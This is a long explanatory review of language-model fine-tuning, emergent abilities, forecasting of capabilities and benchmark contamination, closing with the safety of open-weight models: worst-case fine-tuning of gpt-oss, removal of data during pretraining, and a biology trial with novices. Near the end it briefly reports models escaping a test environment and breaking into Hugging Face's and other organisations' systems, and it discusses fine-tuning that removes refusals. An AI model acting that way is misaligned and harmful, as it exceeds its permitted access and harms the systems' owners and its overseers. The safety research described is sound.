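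The measured preferences came from contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They followed OpenAI's guidelines and agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

When a task required the model to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about as toxic without such a request, and much more toxic when asked to be toxic. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on SQuAD, DROP and translation, although mixing in some pre-training updates reversed much of the decline.

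Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version 79 percent of the time. Good performance on held-out academic tasks evidently did not carry over fully to customers' requests.

### LoRA and QLoRA

OpenAI could afford to update all 175 billion parameters and store the result, but most users could not. At two bytes per parameter, each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to some of the matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced a matrix W with

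W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical dimension and uses a rank of 8. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the counts are

Full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers

LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers

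LoRA trains 1/256 as many parameters as updating the weight matrix W directly would. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but it can change the output in only eight independent directions. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, a developer can add BA to W once and store the sum, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

The table gives results for GPT-3. WikiSQL involves turning questions into database queries, and SAMSum involves summarising conversations.

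| Method | Parameters trained | WikiSQL | MNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

On WikiSQL the differences were within the usual variation between runs, and on the other two tasks LoRA did better. A rank of 1 was enough for some tasks. Hu and colleagues doubted such a low rank would always be enough, since adapting a model to a language it had not learned in pre-training might require changing the whole model.

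In one configuration, the addition took up 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would then take up 354 gigabytes, including the shared original, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. This largely removes the need, as with BERT, to store a whole model for every task.

LoRA still keeps the full model in memory during training. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduces the memory needed by storing the frozen parameters in 4 bits each, while keeping the trained matrices at 16 bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values, and because most parameters are close to zero, QLoRA spaces the values more closely there. It also divides the parameters into blocks of 64 and gives each block its own scale, so that one unusually large number does not reduce the precision of parameters in other blocks. It converts each matrix back to 16 bits before multiplying by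 it.

Full fine-tuning of LLaMA-65B takes over 780 gigabytes of memory, or 12 bytes per parameter, because training has to store gradients and their running averages as well as the parameters. QLoRA fine-tunes the same model in 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU. In Dettmers and colleagues' tests, it matched full fine-tuning only when they added trained matrices to both the attention and feed-forward steps of every layer. Hu and colleagues had added them only to attention.

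The most capable model they made this way, Guanaco 65B, took 24 hours to train and reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on a chatbot test marked by GPT-4. But its rating in head-to-head comparisons, also judged by GPT-4, implies that it would lose to GPT-4 about 87 percent of the time. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that such tests did not reliably measure a chatbot's performance. They also found that 9,000 examples of conversation produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from the FLAN collection.

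### Alpaca's 52,000 instructions

A small group still needs training examples, and paying contractors to write them is expensive. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) generated examples with text-davinci-003, OpenAI's successor to InstructGPT. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written, put some of them in a prompt, and asked the model for more. According to Stanford's notes on the code, they generated 20 instructions per request to save money. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for under $500.

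Generating Alpaca's training data and fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on it cost less than $600 in total. This excludes the far larger sums Meta and OpenAI had spent on the two models Alpaca depended on.

In a small blind evaluation, five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. Taori and colleagues called this preliminary and said only that the two models behaved similarly on single requests. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* adds that Alpaca made up more facts than text-davinci-003. A person comparing two fluent answers can easily miss a false statement in one, so a near tie in preferences can hide a large difference in knowledge. The team soon took down its public demo, citing hosting costs and weaknesses in its content filters.

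### Does further training add ability?

Alpaca's quick success suggests that LLaMA could already do most of what its users wanted and only had to learn the form of an answer. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) generalized this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which style to use with users.

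If so, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers in one consistent style, and fine-tuned LLaMA on them. *OpenScholar* (2024) reports that people judged the resulting model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases. They preferred GPT-4's in the other 57 percent, so although 1,000 examples can achieve a lot, further training might still improve the model.

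*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that studies like *LIMA* show that superficial methods work to some degree but do not measure how much of a fully tuned model's improvement is superficial.

In LoRA, Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 update with the GPT-3 matrix it modified. The update's directions were already present in the matrix, though weakly, and the update was about 20 times as strong in them. The update therefore seems to amplify something the model already had more than it adds something new. But the comparison covered only one type of matrix, on tasks that GPT-3 could already partly do.

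The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters variously cite how few examples a model needs, how few parameters have to change, and how much a good prompt can achieve, which are different claims. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs it. This could put examples, parameter changes and prompts on one scale, since each adds information to the pre-trained model.

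Reinforcement learning on reasoning has made the question more important. A program gives a model a mathematics problem many times, compares each final answer with the correct one, and rewards the attempts that match. Developers now use far more compute for this than OpenAI used for InstructGPT, so evidence from training on 1,000 examples of style may not apply to it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both were allowed enough attempts, often hundreds. For example, an original model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the rate to 60 percent makes the model more reliable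 without extending what it can solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly concentrated the models on solutions they could already find, and that the models had lost some rarer ones.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its score on a standard test by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. But random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, so the result may mainly reflect how Alibaba trained Qwen.

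Nvidia researchers reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code, for over 2,000 steps, which was much longer than usual. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original could not solve no matter how many attempts it had. Gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found.

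A controlled experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how new ability could arise. The researchers invented functions that alter strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled the model to handle longer combinations it had never practised. Because the functions were invented, the model can't have learned to combine them in pre-training, though it may well have learned something general there about following several steps.

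*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used artificial problems to control what a model had met in pre-training. It found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the practice problems were slightly too hard for it, but not when they were already easy or far too hard. Reinforcement learning also needed at least a little relevant material in pre-training. This would explain much of the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues tested models on problems that the original models could often solve.

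Part of the dispute is about what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives some probability to every possible answer, so in a strict sense it can already produce any correct one. But if the original model would need a billion attempts to solve a problem, calling the solution an existing ability is not very informative. There is strong evidence that further training draws out existing ability in the case of style and of problems the model sometimes solves. The best evidence that it adds ability comes from new combinations of skills the model already has. None of these experiments shows further training producing a complex skill from nothing.

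### Longer pre-training and fine-tuning

Further training depends heavily on what a model learned in pre-training, but more pre-training doesn't always help. The main evidence comes from Springer and colleagues, who found that OLMo-1B performed worse after fine-tuning if it had been pre-trained for longer. To find out why, they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models. The longer a model had been pre-trained, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it can damage a long-trained model in the same way. Extra pre-training improves the model by less and less, and eventually the growing damage from fine-tuning outweighs the improvement. Smaller updates during fine-tuning postpone that point, but they also limit how much the model can adapt.

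The number of training tokens may not be the only cause. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (2025) studied a related weakness, the damage from storing a finished model's parameters in fewer bits. They found that this damage increased when the learning rate fell towards the end of training, largely regardless of how much text the model had processed. They did not test fine-tuning, so their result does not refute Springer and colleagues, but it is a reason to check the learning-rate schedule.

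Meta and Alibaba fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-0.6B into usable assistants even though both models were pre-trained for far longer than LLaMA, so long pre-training does not make fine-tuning impossible. It is unknown whether either model would have tuned better after less pre-training, because testing this requires fine-tuning earlier checkpoints from the same run, as Springer and colleagues did with OLMo-1B.

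## Predicting and testing abilities that were not trained for

A copy of BERT fine-tuned on CoLA does one task. Its users could hold back some labelled sentences, count how many the model classified correctly, and know roughly what to expect in use. GPT-3 takes any text as a prompt, so nobody can write a complete list of its tasks.

Developers may learn what a model can do from its users. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a game built on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing. Players found prompts that made it discuss any subject, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. The Anthropic researchers also found that language models could act as simple recommendation systems with hardly any training data for that purpose, and that larger models did this better.

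### Why loss is easier to forecast than an ability

Ganguli and colleagues compared loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to one day's weather. Loss averages over every kind of text, and any one ability affects only a small part of that average.

Suppose one training token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. A model that guesses digits at random has a loss of 2.30 on those tokens, and a model that gives the right digit a probability of 95 percent has a loss of 0.05. Learning to add would then lower the average loss by about 0.00002, too little to see on a graph. The loss curve would look the same whether the model learned to add gradually or all at once.

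Besides GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, Ganguli and colleagues describe two other cases. Every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent, but the full model scored 60 percent. A family of Google models that write programs improved very little as their size grew a hundredfold, then went from solving 6 percent of problems at 68 billion parameters to 13 percent at 138 billion. The researchers worried that a harmful ability could appear in the same way, and that safety experiments on smaller models would then miss it.

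### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays close to chance up to some size and then climbs well above it, so nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the line. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 examples in their appendix. These are a few of the best known:

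| Ability | Where it first appeared | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Mathematical word problems, with the steps written out | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
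| WiC, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

WiC is probably the most instructive example. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Brown and colleagues suspected that the left-to-right design was the cause and suggested training a bidirectional model of similar size. PaLM, another left-to-right model, then scored well above chance simply by being larger. A forecast based on either GPT-3's results or a sensible technical theory of why it failed would have been wrong.

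Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the sizes in the table are not fixed thresholds. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but scored 43.6 percent on TruthfulQA without examples in the prompt, compared with 29.5 percent for Gopher. Likewise, instruction tuning helped T0 at sizes where it had made FLAN worse.

### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a test gives credit only if all L tokens of an answer are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then

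P(whole answer right) ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected mistakes in ten tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Each row removes the same number of mistakes, but nearly all of the rise in the last column comes at the end, when per-token accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.95 and the chance of a perfect answer goes from 11 to 60 percent. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 percent will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and so seem completely unable to do the task. (Mistakes are not really independent, since a model that forgets to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published graphs.)

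Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps became steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under two ways of scoring. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. They also deliberately produced new "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing harsh metrics.

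Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to correct answers rose with model size while their scores stayed flat. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which do not require long answers.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the smoother metrics themselves. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. On a test with four options that are right equally often, a model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, while one that always gives the first option 70 percent and the others 10 percent each scores 1.02. The first model has the better score, but neither can tell a right answer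 from a wrong one. The paper argues that some abilities still emerge under continuous metrics, and ties their appearance to a threshold in pre-training loss.

The explanation that sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric is convincing for arithmetic, where the underlying improvement was steady, but weaker for multiple-choice tests. The jump still matters to anyone who needs the right answer, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. Forecasting GPT-3's addition, rather than drawing a smooth curve afterwards, would have required someone to think of testing addition, measure it in smaller models with a fine-grained metric, and extrapolate.

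### Forecasting test scores from smaller models

Developers do now try this, usually in two steps. They predict a large model's loss from its compute, then use smaller models to work out what score goes with that loss. The simplest version of the second step is

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c come from fitting the smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* and asked how many follow such a line closely. Only 18 did, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

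The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. The same study compares models trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama. When loss is measured on C4, the two groups fall on the same line for HellaSwag. When it is measured on code, the C4 models look much better at HellaSwag for a given loss, presumably because C4's filters removed most code, so its models predict code badly without being any worse at everyday sentences. On CoQA, changing the text used to measure loss reverses which training set looks better.

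Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used. Three showed different trends in the two projects. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but followed a clean line in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one project, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that some of the 28 failures might likewise become predictable with larger models or better measurements, but a forecaster has to decide which tasks to trust before seeing the large model.

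Average performance across tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that single-task accuracy varied a lot between checkpoints of the same model, especially when the model was small, and that bits per byte on the correct answers gave smoother trends. An average over eight tasks can help a developer choose a batch size, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on a task outside those eight.

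More elaborate methods do better. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from training compute and the amount of relevant text in the prompt, and reports accurate results for versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a neural network instead of a formula to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on kinds of model that were not in its training data. However, the method needs earlier scores on a task, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has tested. Its error on an important task could also be much larger than the average.

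Models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially on tasks, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tries to rank models by how well they predict an expert's worked solutions instead of by loss. Further training can also change a model's scores without more pre-training compute, as InstructGPT showed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) accounts for this by estimating the score that the best models reach after further training at each level of pre-training compute. That estimate seems more useful for safety, because others may well adapt a model better than its first developer did.

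### How people's forecasts turned out

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several tests. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 73 forecasters expected on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent in March 2022, beating the second forecast 15 months early. Gopher had already beaten the first forecast with 60.0 percent.

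The forecasters did even worse on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best score was 6.9 percent when they made their forecasts, and they expected it to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50.3 percent. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the results on both MMLU and MATH lay in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasting website limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain the miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH. However, progress was somewhat slower than expected on a test of recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model.

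Some forecasters did better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt found that the results on both tests fell within the ranges that he and the public forecasting site Metaculus had predicted for June 2023. The original website missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt's account of his reasoning is useful because he had listed the sources of improvement beforehand. He had worked out how much a larger model would gain with the same training data, but forgot that developers would also use more data.

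The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a panel of AI experts and forecasters similar questions. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's 2026 post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted in a comment on the post that this was 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them. The forecast was still too low, but the test is too small to show by how much.

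The other question was about time horizons. The research organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for forecasters with strong records and 3 for the public. The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

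These are only a few tests, and people tend to write about forecasts that fail. But the forecast errors on language, mathematics and programming are nearly all in the same direction, and they involve tests that were already widely followed.

### Test questions in the training data

A forecast can also seem to fail because the score is wrong. If a test's questions appeared in a model's training data, the model may have memorized the answers. Suppose a fifth of the questions leaked and the model memorized all of their answers, but it can answer only half of the other questions. It will score 60 percent instead of 50.

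Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had seen test questions in training after discovering a bug in the filter meant to remove them. They flagged every question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text, then scored the model again on the rest. They flagged more than half the questions on a quarter of the tests, but most scores hardly changed. Over 90 percent of the examples in SQuAD 2.0 and DROP were flagged, but the training text contained only the passages, not the questions or answers. On PIQA they flagged 29 percent, and the score without those was three points lower. It is hard to tell whether memorisation caused this drop, because a much smaller model, which could memorise far less, dropped by a similar amount. The unflagged questions may just have been harder. They left out several other tests because the training text contained nearly all of them.

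The method misses questions that somebody has reworded or translated. Training on more text also makes leaks more likely, as DeepMind warned about its own results. Chinchilla's perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher, but Chinchilla had trained on over four times as much text and might have seen more of the test. DeepMind therefore gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench, where it considered leaks less of a concern. Outsiders usually can't check this kind of judgement because they don't have the training text. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that developers should publish the overlap.

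Developers can also train a model on practice questions that resemble a test without copying its questions. The score then overstates how well the model would do on the same subject in a different format.

### Prompts, tools and harnesses

Scores can also be too low because the tester prompted the model badly. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, beats a plain prompt only for models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Testers would have underestimated those models if they had used only plain prompts, and would have dismissed the technique if they had tried it only on small models.

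Tools make a similar difference. The best MATH score that counted for Steinhardt's June 2023 forecasts was 69.6 percent, from a version of GPT-4 without a calculator. GPT-4 later reached 84.3 percent by writing and running code. The forecast rules excluded such results because the test was meant to measure problem-solving, and a short program can try a thousand possible answers. The higher score is the relevant one for judging what GPT-4 can do for a user with a computer.

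Most recent tests run a model inside a harness, which van Duijn and colleagues define as the code around it that builds prompts, calls tools and tracks what has happened so far. If a puzzle takes several hundred moves, too many to fit in the model's context, the same model might fail with a harness that drops the oldest moves but succeed with one that has it keep notes on them.

Running every developer's model in the same harness makes the comparison fairer, but a model that fails a puzzle there may still be able to solve it in a different harness.

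In general, a score on fresh questions is a lower bound on what a model can do. Each success shows that the model and its harness can solve that problem, but a failure may be due to the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts. Someone may later get a higher score by finding a better prompt or fine-tuning the model, as happened repeatedly with GPT-3.

A score overstates a model's ability when the test questions have leaked into its training data, or when the tester tries many prompts and reports the best result on the same questions. It also does so when a test counts a problem as solved if any one of many attempts is right, but the user can't tell which one. Guessing also inflates multiple-choice scores. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, which has four options per question. A model would get about the same score by knowing the answers to 25 percent of the questions and guessing the rest.

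Both kinds of error can affect the same test. A model might have memorized a fifth of the questions and do worse than it could on the rest because of a poor prompt. Nobody could tell from the score which error was larger.

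## Safety of models that others can adapt

A test score describes a model as it was when tested, but other people can change the model afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues gave two reasons for concern in 2021. Every system built on a foundation model inherits the model's flaws, and the model's developers can't foresee what others will use it for, because its abilities emerge from training instead of being designed individually. Together, these could let an unnoticed flaw spread through thousands of products.

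### Inherited flaws and unforeseen uses

In 2021, nearly all the best language systems were adapted from a few models such as BERT and T5. Google Search, with 4 billion users, relied partly on BERT.

Suppose five employers screen job applications with separate programs, and each program wrongly rejects 10 percent of good applicants. All five would reject only one good applicant in 100,000 if their mistakes were independent, but one in ten if the programs inherited the same mistakes from one model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested for this effect and found that sharing training data appears to make it stronger. Using separate base models may therefore protect applicants less than it seems, since GPT-3, T5, BLOOM and LLaMA all drew on Common Crawl.

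Further training can reduce a model's flaw without removing it. InstructGPT, which was adapted from GPT-3, made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on some tasks. Bommasani and colleagues' claim that adapted models inherit flaws "blindly" now looks too strong.

The evidence that makers can't foresee uses is stronger. GPT-3's users found abilities that OpenAI had not listed, and by 2026 models sometimes surprised their developers in the developers' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, later said that AI companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Failing to foresee a model's behaviour is slightly different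 from failing to foresee what customers will do with it. But OpenAI had far more control over its own test than it has over its customers, so their uses are probably harder to foresee.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained refusals, even unintentionally. A company that runs a closed model can monitor its use, ban users and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options once the model's parameters are public, as Meta did when LLaMA leaked.

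### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which the researchers considered inadequate because a determined attacker would change the model first. They kept the fine-tuned versions private.

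The researchers assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on specialist questions and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 exercises from hacking competitions.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The fine-tuned model was still much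 worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

After the cybersecurity training, scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either field.

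The study could not rule out that others will get more out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try further pre-training on biology. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those could do. This somewhat strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of the models already available, but it does not show that those models were safe.

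Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss risk that builds up across releases. If every new open model is 2 points better than the last on some dangerous task, each release looks harmless, but after ten releases open models are 20 points better.

### Leaving biology out of pre-training

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it pre-trained gpt-oss. This seems to have made no difference, because the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

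In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tried to remove the relevant text from the training data altogether. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible military or terrorist uses. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong version of the filter dropped all flagged documents, 8.4 percent of the pre-training set. A weaker version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the model.

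The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters, and tested them on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a stricter version, where a model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models scored close to chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

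O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose safeguards were added by later training. In earlier work, such safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, even with no biological purpose, undid one of the later safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge. Adapted models evidently inherit gaps in knowledge as well as flaws, and the gaps may be harder to repair.

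Filtering has a major weakness, however. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it well, so a search tool could supply much of what pre-training left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool might not need the model. An additional safeguard helped against supplied passages, but no combination they tried withstood both those passages and fine-tuning at once.

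They also concede that 305 million tokens is not much, about 0.06 percent of what the models processed in pre-training. An attacker who can fine-tune on that many tokens can probably fine-tune on more, though suitable text may be hard to get. An earlier team had spent over $200,000 creating the documents and test questions borrowed for this study.

This experiment does not show whether filtering works as well in much larger models, which might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of biology. Filtering also seems to suit only some problems. It has worked much less well against a tendency to write toxic text, which does not depend on any particular fact, than against precise technical facts, which come from a small number of documents.

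### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All these biology results come from written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help people with no laboratory training do the physical work. Of the 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, 77 had language models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. They spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each participant was in.

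The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five without them (6.6 percent).

The models may still have helped a little. In the group that had them, 69 percent of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models reached the step. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

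So few people finished that the main comparison is weak. If access to language models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, as had specialists and experienced forecasters, who predicted 27 percent with language models and 12 percent without. People have usually underestimated benchmark scores, but here they overestimated how much models with good scores would help a beginner.

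Participants used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. These models were over a year old by December 2026. The versions in the trial had no safety classifiers, so blocked answers probably don't explain the result, but lack of practice with the models might. Forty percent of participants with language models never uploaded an image for help, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

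The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real project harder. It provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. It is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about later models.

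Test scores may translate into harm more directly in cybersecurity, because the work happens on a computer. The models that broke into Hugging Face exploited a previously unknown flaw in internal software. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that in separate tests with an accidental internet connection, Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three organisations by fairly simple means such as weak passwords. o3 and gpt-oss had failed on simulated networks a year earlier, but those results were no longer a good guide to what the best models could do.

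### How far open models lag behind

These were closed models, so defenders have until open models catch up to get ready. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it found the latest date on which no closed model had been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

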